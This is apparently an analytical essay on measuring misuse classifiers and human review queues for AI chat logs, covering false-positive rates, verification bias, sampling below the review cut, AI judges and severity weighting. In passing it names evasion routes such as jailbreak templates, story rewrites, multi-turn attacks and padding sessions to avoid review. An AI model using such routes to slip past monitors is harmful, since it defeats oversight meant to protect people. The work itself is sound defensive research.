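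The 0.38-percentage-point increase that Sharma and colleagues found corresponds to about 19 conversations out of 5,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.59 points, or 2,300 to 5,900 false alarms a day on the invented log. Estimating a false-positive rate to within a fifth of its value requires about 100 false positives. At a rate of 0.05%, that takes 200,000 benign transcripts.

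The benign examples also have to be different transcripts. Copying them until they reach a realistic proportion adds no information, as the copied controls in the prostate study showed. Near-copies add less information than distinct examples. Kramár and colleagues made their long benign prompts by surrounding ordinary coding questions with public code, so the 812 prompts may provide fewer than 812 independent chances for a false positive.

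The test set can contain far fewer harmful transcripts than harmless ones. With 400 varied attacks, a measured recall of 90% is accurate to about three percentage points, or three harmful transcripts a day on the invented log. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate changes the number of flags by 1,000.

A provider has plenty of benign transcripts in its own log, and Anthropic has used them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their final system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier records its decisions without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate a million queries would produce 500 flags, exactly the invented review budget. (A million transcripts would produce more if many of them contain several queries.)

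Of the published numbers, this one comes closest to describing a real review queue. It includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the share of traffic flagged by mistake can't be higher than this figure. It doesn't give the precision, and nobody knows how many dangerous requests were in that month's traffic, so we can't tell how many the system missed.

### The wrong kind of benign traffic

Even a large benign test set can understate the false positive rate if its conversations are easier to classify than those in the log. Two of Anthropic's systems had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The production traffic was easier in this case, but the systems' refusal rates on it differed almost twofold despite matching on WildChat.

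Classifiers wrongly flag harmless questions much more often when the questions are close to the forbidden subject. The classifiers that raised refusals on general traffic by 0.38 percentage points blocked an extra 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry conversations. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for AI models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. Sharma and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry, because larger classifiers made fewer of them.

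The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short harmless questions about security and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. The two security percentages are consistent with test sets of only 149 prompts and 61 conversations, so they are rough estimates.

Harmless security questions of this kind can still determine whether a classifier is usable. Suppose they make up 1% of the benign transcripts on the invented log. The variant probe that did so well in the table flagged 6% of such questions at its stricter setting. At that rate, they would add about 600 false alarms a day, raising the total from 479 flags to nearly 1,080. More than half the flags would then come from about 1% of the traffic, and staff reading flags at random would catch about 37 harmful transcripts instead of 79.

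BELLS found a cruder failure, in which some products flagged anything written in the style of a known jailbreak, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe. But its score excludes harmless prompts in jailbreak form, along with borderline prompts, on the grounds that both are ambiguous. A product can therefore flag every harmless prompt in jailbreak form without lowering its score. Excluding these prompts seems a mistake if the score is meant to guide a provider whose users write role-play, paste odd templates or encode text for innocent reasons.

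### Manufactured attacks

Real misuse is too rare and too sensitive to fill a test set, so developers create their own examples. About 4,000 of the 6,500 harmful prompts in the low-cost monitor study came from a fixed list of dangerous biology questions, which software had translated, encoded or wrapped in jailbreak templates. In the 2025 Anthropic test, all the jailbreak attempts were aimed at getting answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons. Thousands of disguised versions of ten questions are good evidence of how well a classifier handles disguises, but weak evidence of how well it handles a new question.

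Recall also varies a great deal with the kind of attack. At its main setting, the selected Gemini probe caught:

- 98% of attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks
- 91% of plain short attacks
- 74% of attacks that built up over several turns
- 58% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories

The known jailbreaks make up more than four-fifths of the attacks in the test set, so pooled recall would be much higher than the probe's recall on the other kinds. The weighted error avoids this by giving each kind of attack the same weight. On the invented log, staff reading 500 of the probe's flags at random would catch about seven harmful transcripts a day if all the misuse looked like the first group, and about four if it looked like the last. The false positive rate had a much larger effect in the earlier table, where varying it moved the number caught between 6 and 79.

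Reviewers who read only the highest-scoring transcripts will miss an attack that scores near the bottom, and a manufactured test set can hide how often this happens. BELLS recorded a detection rate of zero for LLM Guard and Prompt Guard on undisguised requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as weapons and malware. Both products are better at detecting familiar jailbreaks, so a test set made mostly of those would have shown respectable recall despite these misses.

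## Can the measures be estimated when most transcripts are never read?

A provider that distrusts manufactured test sets can measure a classifier on its own log. But a transcript gets a label only when someone reads it, and people read only 500 of the day's 1,000,000 transcripts in the invented log.

Once the staff finish the queue, they know catches at K and precision at K exactly, apart from their own mistakes. In the running example, these are 60 and 12%. Recall also depends on the total number of harmful transcripts in the log, which a real provider doesn't know. ROC area and average precision depend on that total and on where the missed transcripts rank.

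### What happens if unread means benign

The easiest way out is to count every unread transcript as benign. Here is what that does to classifiers A and B from the fixed-budget comparison:

| | A, true value | A, unread counted as benign | B, true value | B, unread counted as benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| ROC area | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.9998 |
| Average precision | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

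A gets a perfect score on all three measures while missing 70 harmful transcripts.

In medicine, this kind of error is called verification bias. It arises when doctors check for the disease mainly in people who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those are ill. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those are ill. Among the biopsied patients, recall is 50/55, or 91%, and the false positive rate is 25/60, or 42%.

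The usual correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans are ill, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans are. If 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans are ill, then 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans are. Recall falls to 67/117, or 57%, and the false positive rate falls to 9%.

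The correction needs biopsies from some people who tested negative, and the choice of whom to biopsy can't depend on anything else that predicts illness. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, recommend verifying the disease status of a random share of people who test negative. Their data come from a prostate study that offered a biopsy to any man who was positive on at least one of three tests. Only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, which was done because software had spotted a lesion. The correction had to treat him as representative of 220 others.

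A review queue is worse off still, because normally nobody reads anything below the cut.

### Random reading below the cut

So the provider has to read some low-scored transcripts. Forty harmful ones remain among the 999,500 unread, and a random sample of 10,000 contains 0.4 of them on average. About two times in three, it contains none. Reviewers would have to read about 250,000 transcripts to find ten on average, which would take 500 days at 500 a day. Search-engine researchers have the same problem. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) reports that random selection within a normal judging budget can be expected to find no relevant documents for most collections.

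Finding no harmful transcripts in a sample of 10,000 is only weak evidence that few were missed. The log could still hold about 300 missed transcripts, which would put recall at 17%. Each harmful transcript in the sample represents 100 in the log, so finding one gives an estimated recall of 38%, and finding two gives 23%.

The estimated number of misses is right on average, but the recall computed from it isn't, because the estimate is in the denominator (*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, 2012). Estimated recall on this log averages about 78% over all possible samples of 10,000, while true recall is 60%.

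To show how badly this affects ROC area, Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients with a true ROC area of 0.750 and verified about 10% of them, favouring those with high test results. In five repetitions on the same patients, the corrected ROC area ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. Published results can be just as unstable. One study reported a corrected recall of 100% for a cervical disease test, but a single missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

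### Using the scores to choose what to read

Reviewers find more of the missed transcripts if they read more heavily where the scores are higher. In stratified sampling, the provider divides the unread transcripts into bands by score. If band h holds N_h transcripts, people read n_h of them at random and find x_h harmful ones, then:

Estimated misses = sum over bands of x_h × (N_h / n_h)

The factor N_h/n_h is the inverse of a transcript's chance of being read, so a find from a thinly read band counts for more. If p_h is the harmful share of a band, the variance is:

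Variance = sum over bands of N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h × (1 − n_h/N_h)

Suppose that most of the 40 missed transcripts rank fairly close to the cut, and that people read 10,000 transcripts in all:

| Ranks | Missed harmful transcripts | Reads | Weight of each find | Expected finds | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 to 10,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 4.75 | 6.3 | 112 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 8 | 3,000 | 30 | 0.27 | 232 |
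| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 2 | 5,000 | 180 | 0.01 | 358 |

The standard error is the square root of the total variance, or about 26, compared with 63 for a simple random sample of the same size. This way of splitting the reads is close to the best possible, even though half of them go to a band where reviewers will find nothing in about 99 samples out of 100. In the other one, the band adds 180 missed transcripts to the estimate.

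Skipping the bottom band is risky because an attack that the classifier doesn't recognise at all would be there. On these numbers, skipping it would cause an error of only two transcripts, but a provider can't know that in advance.

A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but does not bias it, because people still decide which transcripts are harmful, as *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains. The gain can be large when the target is more common. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), analysts tested how well a language model found paragraphs about wages, which made up about 7% of the text. Dividing 600 reads equally among ten score bands cut the standard error of recall from 0.034 to 0.014.

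Pinterest uses a smoother version to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, draw each item with a probability proportional to its views times (score^γ + ε), then weight it by the inverse of that probability. The small constant ε gives every item a chance of being drawn. Using scores raised the share of violations in the samples by 6 to 11 times, but relying on them too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, γ = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46% compared with ignoring the scores, but γ = 4 made it almost three times as wide as γ = 1, because an occasional low-scored violation then has a very large weight.

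A provider with 500 reads a day that set aside 50 for sampling would need 200 days to reach a sample of 10,000. If the 60 harmful transcripts it catches each day are spread evenly over the queue, it would catch about six fewer a day, or about 1,200 fewer over the whole period, to learn the daily number of misses to within about 26. A smaller sample, aimed at detecting a large new blind spot, seems a better use of reads.

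### Average precision and ROC area from a sample

Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, estimate average precision by treating it as a probability in a random experiment. Suppose we pick a harmful transcript at random and call its rank k, then pick a rank at random from 1 to k. Average precision is the probability that the transcript at the second rank is harmful.

With probability 1/k the second pick is the same transcript, which is known to be harmful. Otherwise it lies above, where the sample gives an estimate. If the sample contains r harmful and b benign transcripts above rank k:

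Estimated precision at k = 1/k + [(k − 1)/k] × (r + ε)/(r + b + 2ε)

The small constant ε avoids dividing zero by zero. Averaging over the harmful transcripts in the sample gives the estimate, known as inferred average precision. (The original formula has another factor for documents outside the set to be sampled.)

Yilmaz and Aslam tested it on a standard search collection by hiding most of the relevance judgements. The typical error in a search system's mean score was 0.019 with 30% of the judgements left and 0.046 with 5%. Those means cover 50 search topics, but a day's log is more like one topic. They also replaced any sample that had no relevant document, but a random 10,000 transcripts from the whole invented log would contain no harmful ones 37% of the time. If nobody has read anything above rank k, the constant ε makes the fraction one half, which is far too high for a log like this.

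A later version allows some ranks to be sampled more densely than others. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) describes its use in a video-search competition, with more judgements near the top because those ranks contribute most. A review queue takes this to the limit, since people read all of the top 500. If C is the number of catches and M the estimated number of misses:

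Average precision ≈ (sum of precisions at the catches + weighted sum of estimated precisions at the sampled misses) / (C + M)

With 60 catches spread evenly over the queue, the first sum is exactly 7.2. The 40 misses in the table would add only about 0.7, because precision is low below the cut. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from M, and the variance of the estimated average precision (AP) is roughly AP² × Var(M) / (C + M)². Here the estimate is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.02.

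ROC area is much harder to estimate. It depends on how far down the list the missed harmful transcripts are, and one found near the bottom has both a low rank and a large weight. In the stratified example, the true ROC area is 0.98. A typical sample with no harmful transcripts from the bottom band gives an estimate of 0.99. Finding one at rank 500,000 would lower the estimate to about 0.67.

### An AI judge as a second reader

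An AI judge, a language model asked whether a transcript is harmful, could read all 999,500 transcripts. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 0.1% of benign ones, which would be better than most of the published error rates in the previous section. It would flag 36 of the 40 harmful transcripts the classifier missed, along with 999 benign ones. If all 1,035 were counted as misses, the classifier's recall would appear to be 5% instead of 60%.

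Dobi and colleagues, who also use AI labels, give the standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, for a judge with recall r and false positive rate f:

True share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

With exact error rates, this recovers the 40 misses. But the provider has to estimate the false positive rate f, and a test of the judge on 10,000 benign transcripts would produce about 10 false positives, give or take three. If it produced 13, the corrected number of misses would be about −290. Reducing the standard error to 10 transcripts would take more than 12 million labelled benign transcripts, so the correction is useless at this prevalence.

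It makes more sense for people to read whatever the judge flags. Reading those 1,035 transcripts is about two days' work and finds 36 of the 40. The judge's false positives then take up reviewers' time but don't distort the result. People would still have to sample the transcripts the judge passed as benign.

The weakest assumption is that the judge recognises 90% of what the classifier missed, because a judge built on a similar model may miss the same things. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) raises this concern about search, where a language model that both ranks and judges documents may confirm its own rankings. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, so another Claude model would not be an independent check. Even if the judge flags few transcripts, the classifier may have missed many. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which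 monitored AI agents handling transactions, recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure.

### Comparing two classifiers

Choosing between classifiers is easier than measuring either of them, because both face the same unknown number of harmful transcripts. Suppose that classifier A is in use and the provider is considering B. Their queues for the same day overlap like this:

| | Transcripts | Harmful |
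|---|---|---|
| In both queues | 200 | 25 |
| Only in A's queue | 300 | 5 |
| Only in B's queue | 300 | 35 |

Staff have read all of A's queue and found 30 harmful transcripts. They have read only 200 of B's 500 transcripts and found 25. If they count the other 300 as benign, A seems better, although B would have caught 60 if staff had read all 500.

Search researchers often face this problem because they usually judge only the top results pooled from several systems and count everything else as irrelevant. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) removed from the pool the documents that only one family of systems had found, and repeated this for each of six families. This produced 19 wrong orderings between pairs of systems, and judging the removed documents corrected all 19.

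Old pools can be more reliable than this suggests. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested modern systems on a collection from 1999. Assessors judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant ones, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed. But the original pool combined the top 100 results from 71 varied runs, some of which had people helping to search, and a log filtered by one classifier is far less varied.

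A fair comparison requires reading both queues, which hold 800 transcripts here. Staff have already read 500 of them, so B adds 300 reads. B has 35 catches that A lacks and A has 5 that B lacks, so B is ahead by 30. The 25 shared catches don't affect this difference. In total, B has 60 catches and A has 30, so B's recall is twice A's, even though neither recall is known. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) describes the same result for medical trials that verify only positive tests. When the tests go to separate groups, the result requires equal prevalence in both, so a provider shouldn't compare B's catches this month with A's last month.

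One day isn't enough to compare A and B when there are few unique catches. If B had seven and A had three, ten flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

A provider can also save reads by sampling only where the queues differ. Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, show that items with the same weight in both rankings reveal nothing about the difference, and for catches at K that covers every transcript in both queues. If D transcripts are in only one queue and people read n of them at random:

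Estimated lead of B = (D/n) × (B's unique catches − A's unique catches)

If reviewers read n of the D transcripts, the variance of B's estimated lead is about (D²/n) × (q − d²) × (1 − n/D), where q is the harmful share of the D transcripts and d is B's lead divided by D. Reading 200 of the 600 transcripts gives an estimated lead of 30 with a standard error of 9.

Reading both queues shows which classifier catches more harmful transcripts, but it can still give the wrong answer about which has the higher ROC area. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, found this problem in a model of trials where everyone who is positive on either test gets the definitive examination and the rest get a less sensitive follow-up. On the invented log, A has the higher true ROC area. But if the 65 harmful transcripts in the two queues were treated as the only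 ones, and each classifier ranked the other's unique catches like its typical misses, B would appear better, with 0.992 to A's 0.989.

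## What if some harms are rarer and worse than others?

Providers look for very different kinds of misuse at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven, including scams, influence operations, conventional weapons and biological misuse. Some of the worst kinds are very rare. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million accounts banned for all reasons in the first half of 2026, but only 193 reports of grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, states that hundreds of users have made such requests since the summer of 2025.

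ROC area and average precision give every harmful transcript equal weight, regardless of how severe the harm is. Suppose 90 of the invented log's 100 harmful transcripts are fraud and 10 are requests for help with weapons. The overall ROC area is then 0.9 times the ROC area for fraud plus 0.1 times the ROC area for weapons. A classifier that gets 0.99 on fraud and ranks weapons requests at random has an overall ROC area of 0.941, slightly higher than a classifier that gets 0.94 on both.

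### The third theorem

McDermott and colleagues argue that average precision is also biased towards whatever is common. Their third theorem is about two groups of people, and swaps that would correct the order of two neighbours in the ranking. As the prevalence in one group falls towards zero while the other group stays the same, the probability approaches 1 that the swap that raises average precision most involves two members of the higher-prevalence group.

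The theorem requires perfect calibration only in the low-prevalence group, where the classifier's scores must be accurate probabilities. Calibration limits how many members of this group can score high. If only 10 of its 10,000 members are positive, no more than about 20 can score 0.5 or higher, because at least half of those must be positive. As positives disappear from the group, its high scores disappear too. The mistakes near the top of the list, which affect average precision most by the second theorem, are then all in the other group.

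This limit is extreme because, in a test set of fixed size, the expected number of positives in the rarer group also falls to zero, and a group with no positives has no misordered within-group pairs to correct. The theorem doesn't establish how rare positives must be before the bias appears, so the experiments matter more.

McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, with prevalences of 5% and 1% and a ROC area of about 0.85. In the first test, with 200 people in each group, they corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps. To improve average precision they corrected the highest-scored mistake, and to improve ROC area they corrected a random one. In the second test, with 100 people in each group, they repeatedly shuffled scores by up to three places and kept the best of 15 shuffles by the chosen metric. This is closer to real tuning, because a change can make part of the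 ranking worse. Optimising for ROC area improved both groups together. Optimising for average precision favoured the 5% group in both tests, and in the shuffling test the ROC area of the 1% group fell.

The first test mostly illustrates the second theorem because it always corrects the highest-scored mistake, which builds in that theorem's ordering. The shuffling test is better evidence, but 1% of 100 people is one person, so the rarer group's result depends on where one positive ranks in each of 20 simulated datasets.

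They also trained models on four public datasets, which record income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care. Splitting each by sex and by race gave eight comparisons. In each, they measured how strongly a model's overall average precision correlated with a ROC area gap favouring the higher-prevalence group, and compared this with the correlation for overall ROC area. Results were mixed when the groups' prevalences were close, but average precision favoured the higher-prevalence group more when they were further apart. The rank correlation between the prevalence ratio and the size of this effect was 0.905.

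The correlation is strong but comes from only eight points across four datasets. The largest ratio of prevalence between groups was 2.8 (30.1% of one sex had high incomes, against 10.7% of the other), and no group had a prevalence below 9%. By contrast, fraud could easily outnumber weapons requests by a hundred to one.

### From groups of people to kinds of misuse

We can only infer how these results apply to common fraud and rare weapons requests, since McDermott and colleagues tested neither. The first difficulty is that their groups include negatives. A benign transcript isn't an example of fraud or weapons misuse, so we have to group transcripts by topic rather than by type of harm.

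Suppose 10,000 transcripts concern payments, of which 90 are fraud, and another 10,000 concern dangerous chemistry or biology, of which 10 are weapons requests. A calibrated classifier gives a score of about 60% to 150 payment transcripts, including all the fraud, and a score of about 1% to 1,000 chemistry and biology transcripts, including all the weapons requests. Everything else scores lower.

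Staff who read the top 500 transcripts catch all 90 frauds and three or four of the ten weapons requests, so only weapons requests are left to find. Moving the third fraud from rank 5 to rank 4 raises average precision by 0.0015, while moving the first weapons request from rank 250 to rank 249 raises it by 0.000015. The fraud's move therefore raises average precision a hundred times as much, even though staff already catch every fraud.

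It fails if the classifier is as sure about weapons as about fraud. The ten weapons requests would then rank near the top, and correcting a mistake among them would count as much as correcting one among the fraud requests at the same ranks. They lose weight only when the classifier is less sure about them. Rarity makes that likely, because developers have fewer real examples to train on, but doesn't guarantee it.

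The classifiers' scores may also be poorly calibrated. Anthropic runs a separate classifier for each type of violation, and developers often train such classifiers on artificial datasets full of harmful examples. If the weapons classifier's scores are too high on the real log, harmless chemistry questions will fill the top of a combined queue.

McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC area when scarce resources have to be shared fairly between groups. Their fairness argument doesn't carry over well to types of harm, because a provider doesn't owe fraud and weapons equal attention in the way a hospital owes men and women equally good predictions. The provider should care about weapons requests because they could do more damage, and ROC area doesn't account for that either.

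### Ten frauds or three weapons requests

Now suppose that the provider's current classifier catches 48 frauds and 2 weapons requests in 500 reviews. One proposed change would add ten fraud catches, and another would add three weapons catches. The provider values a fraud catch at 1 and a weapons catch at 20. The average precision in the table assumes that catches are spread evenly over the queue and that misses rank far below it:

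| | Fraud | Weapons | All catches | Severity-weighted catches | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current classifier | 48 | 2 | 50 | 88 | 0.05 |
| With the fraud change | 58 | 2 | 60 | 98 | 0.07 |
| With the weapons change | 48 | 5 | 53 | 148 | 0.06 |

The fraud change scores higher on plain catches and average precision, but the weapons change scores 50 points higher when catches are weighted by severity. Precision, recall and net benefit agreed with catches at a fixed number of reviews only because every catch had the same value.

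Average precision could be higher for the weapons change by luck. If the three newly caught weapons transcripts took the top three places in the queue, average precision would rise to about 0.09. It would rise just as much if three newly caught fraud transcripts took those places instead.

The weighted total is noisier than the plain count because much of it depends on a few transcripts. If a change made no real difference to weapons requests, but the two versions differed on three of them, all three differences would favour the new version by chance one time in eight. A provider would want to see the gain repeated over several days before accepting a change that catches ten fewer frauds a day.

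### Separate budgets

Severity-weighted catches work best when one team reads everything, all transcripts take about the same time to review, and the provider has agreed on the weights. Those conditions often don't hold. For example, a reviewer who can spot a romance scam may not be able to tell whether a synthesis route is dangerous.

The provider can instead give each harm its own queue, say 400 reads a day for fraud and 100 for weapons. Within each queue, an unweighted count of catches is again enough to choose a classifier. *Robust and fair work allocation* (2022) studies this problem at Meta, where outside partners supply reviewers who differ in language and training. The planner must cover the predicted volume in every category and then divide any spare capacity fairly, because volumes are uncertain and different people in the company care about different categories.

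Average precision depends on prevalence, which differs between weapons and fraud, so a lower score for weapons doesn't show that the weapons classifier is worse. *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox for testing models, gives the same warning.

Separate budgets are best when reviewers can't switch between harms, or when the provider wants to guarantee some attention to each harm every day. They waste reads when there are few cases of one harm to find. A fixed split also implies a weight for each harm. If one in 25 of the lowest-ranked fraud transcripts that reviewers read is a real case, and one in 500 of the lowest-ranked weapons transcripts they read is, keeping that split makes sense only if catching a weapons case is worth at least as much as catching 20 fraud cases.

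Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, simulated a choice of this kind for Facebook's human reviewers. Under one rule, staff worked through segments A, B and C in strict order. Under the other, 40% of jobs came from B and 60% from A and C together, taking A first. Strict order produced more value when there were few reviewers, because nearly all of them worked on A. The split did better when there were more reviewers, because under strict order staff had to finish B before reaching C, where many of the valuable jobs were. Strict order might have kept its lead if C had ranked above B. But Makhijani and colleagues warn that it can leave a low-ranked queue with no reviews at all.

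### Value per minute of reading

Both approaches count reads, but a reviewer can judge a short chat in a couple of minutes, while an agent session may take twenty. When time is the real limit, the natural ranking is:

Priority = chance that the transcript is harmful × severity / minutes to read it

Makhijani and colleagues call a similar quantity "review value", the bad experiences prevented relative to the effort of reviewing. The table applies the formula to three transcripts, with the same severities as before:

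| Transcript | Chance harmful | Severity | Minutes | Value per read | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fraud chat | 40% | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Short weapons chat | 5% | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Long weapons session | 5% | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The fraud chat ranks first by classifier score, last by value per read, and between the two weapons transcripts by value per minute.

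This ranking gets the most value from a shift if the chances are calibrated across harms, the reading times are predictable and no single transcript takes up much of the shift. But someone could hide misuse by padding a session until nobody thinks it worth reading. Summaries like those Sumers and colleagues built would help by shortening the reading, as would reserving some time for long sessions.

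The formula also leaves out the harm done while a transcript waits for review. On social media, harm grows as more people see a post. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a Meta system that multiplies severity by predicted future views plus a constant, then reviews the post whose value is changing fastest. Private chats have no audience, but a scammer using one can find new victims every hour. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) gives an example in which some rules always pick the job that looks most harmful to leave waiting. Those rules put every new video first, while a better rule saves capacity by leaving some videos unreviewed.

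A modest severity weight may achieve much of what a large one would. In another simulation, Makhijani and colleagues ranked posts by predicted views and boosted those about civic issues, health or COVID. A weight of about 4 gave at least half of the possible gain in coverage of these topics and reduced overall coverage modestly. They used simulated data and disguised the scales of their graphs, so their results don't justify using the same weight for misuse.

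### Fifty hits on one account

A provider usually acts on accounts rather than individual transcripts. When OpenAI finds an offence serious enough for a ban, it may disable the account and ban the user's other accounts. Fifty harmful transcripts from one person may therefore lead to a single decision.

Suppose that one account produced 50 of the day's 100 harmful transcripts, and 50 other accounts produced one each. Classifier D puts the heavy user's 50 transcripts in the first 50 places and ranks the rest far below the queue. Classifier E misses the heavy user but catches 30 of the other accounts, spread evenly over the 500 places. Each benign transcript comes from a different account, and an account's score is the highest score among its transcripts:

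| | Classifier D | Classifier E |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts caught | 50 | 30 |
| Average precision by transcript | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Harmful accounts caught | 1 | 30 |
| Average precision by account | 0.020 | 0.035 |

Counting by account reverses the ranking on both measures. Reviewers using D could also have stopped after the first few of that user's transcripts and read other transcripts instead.

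Banks have the same problem, because investigators who contact a cardholder check all the card's recent transactions. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* therefore counts several frauds on one card as one detection. On the first test day of its simulated data, 26 of the top 100 transactions and 24 of the top 100 cards were fraudulent. Counting by card made little difference because the day's 55 frauds were spread over 50 cards. The handbook also removes a card from later days once investigators have detected it. A provider replaying old logs to compare classifiers should do the same with accounts, since a banned account produces no more transcripts.

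In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) calculated average precision by transaction and by card on real payments, about 0.026% of which were fraudulent. One model used a card's four previous transactions, and another used one previous and three later ones. The second model scored higher by transaction (0.323 to 0.313) but lower by card (0.317 to 0.326). These gaps are within the variation between training runs, so the data don't show a real reversal. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a version that scores a compromised card by its first fraudulent transaction, which rewards early detection. Early detection matters because only about 30% of the compromised cards were blocked within a day of the first fraud.

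An account isn't always the right unit, because fifty scam conversations may involve fifty victims, and one person may run fifty accounts. A user with many hits isn't necessarily especially dangerous, either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The median account used 16 attack techniques. The group behind a major espionage campaign used 30 and received the highest possible risk score, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

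### Who decides that one harm is twenty times worse?

One objection to severity weights is that they are subjective. No experiment can show that a weapons request is 20 times as bad as a fraud, and a developer could choose weights that give its preferred classifier the highest score.

Criminologists have tried to limit this freedom. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*, from the University of Cambridge, takes its weights from the starting points in official sentencing guidelines, so that they reflect a public process and cost police little to use. Average sentences are an alternative, but they partly reflect offenders' earlier convictions. The Police Foundation (2017) also points out that the frauds that reach court may be unusually severe, in which case weights based on actual sentences would be too high for fraud as a whole. Weights for AI misuse could be too high for the same reason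 if they are based only on cases that a provider investigated in depth.

Guru and colleagues give each account up to 100 points by adding scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact. They chose not to multiply the scores because working malware with no known victim would then score zero. The sum is useful for deciding which accounts deserve attention, but an account with 80 points isn't necessarily twice as harmful as one with 40, so these scores can't be used directly as the severity in the formula above.

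Counting each catch as one is still a judgement about severity, because it gives ten frauds more weight than three weapons requests. *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* makes the same argument about crime, saying in its abstract that adding up crimes as if they were all equal distorts risk assessment and the allocation of resources. Averaging the recall for each harm also sets weights, but it bases them on rarity rather than severity. With 90 frauds and 10 weapons requests, a weapons catch counts as much as nine fraud catches, and so would a catch from an equally rare kind of spam.

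A provider can often choose without settling on an exact weight. In the example with ten frauds and three weapons requests, the weapons change is better whenever catching one weapons request is worth more than catching 3.3 frauds. Someone who puts the figure at 5 would therefore make the same choice as someone who puts it at 500.

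## Do reviewers miss more when harmful transcripts are rare?

Every count of catches so far has assumed that a person who reads a harmful transcript recognises it. Real reviewers sometimes don't, and they sometimes mark a benign transcript as harmful. Two numbers describe these mistakes. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the chance that a person who reads a harmful transcript recognises it as harmful. The reviewer false alarm rate, f, is the chance that a person who reads a benign transcript marks it as harmful. In a queue of K transcripts with T harmful ones, each harmful transcript adds s to the expected number of confirmed cases, and each benign one adds f to the expected number of mistakes:

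Expected confirmed catches = s × T

Expected wrongful confirmations = f × (K − T)

In the fixed-budget comparison, classifiers A and B put 30 and 60 harmful transcripts into queues of 500, so A's queue is 6% harmful and B's is 12%. If s is 80% and f is 2%, staff confirm 24 harmful transcripts with A and 48 with B, and wrongly confirm about nine benign ones with either. About 28% of the cases confirmed from A's queue are then mistakes, compared with 15% from B's.

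As long as s is the same for both queues, B stays ahead. A overtakes it only if reviewers recognise the harmful transcripts in A's queue more than twice as often as those in B's. That could happen if A finds blatant misuse and B finds subtle misuse. If reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful transcripts in A's queue and 40% of those in B's, they confirm 28.5 from A and 24 from B. But s may also depend on how many harmful transcripts the queue contains, and psychologists have run many experiments on that.

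### People miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search artificial baggage scans for a target. When the share of scans with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Rarity also seems to make professionals miss more at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, so about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, half of which showed cancer. The group missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in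 the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

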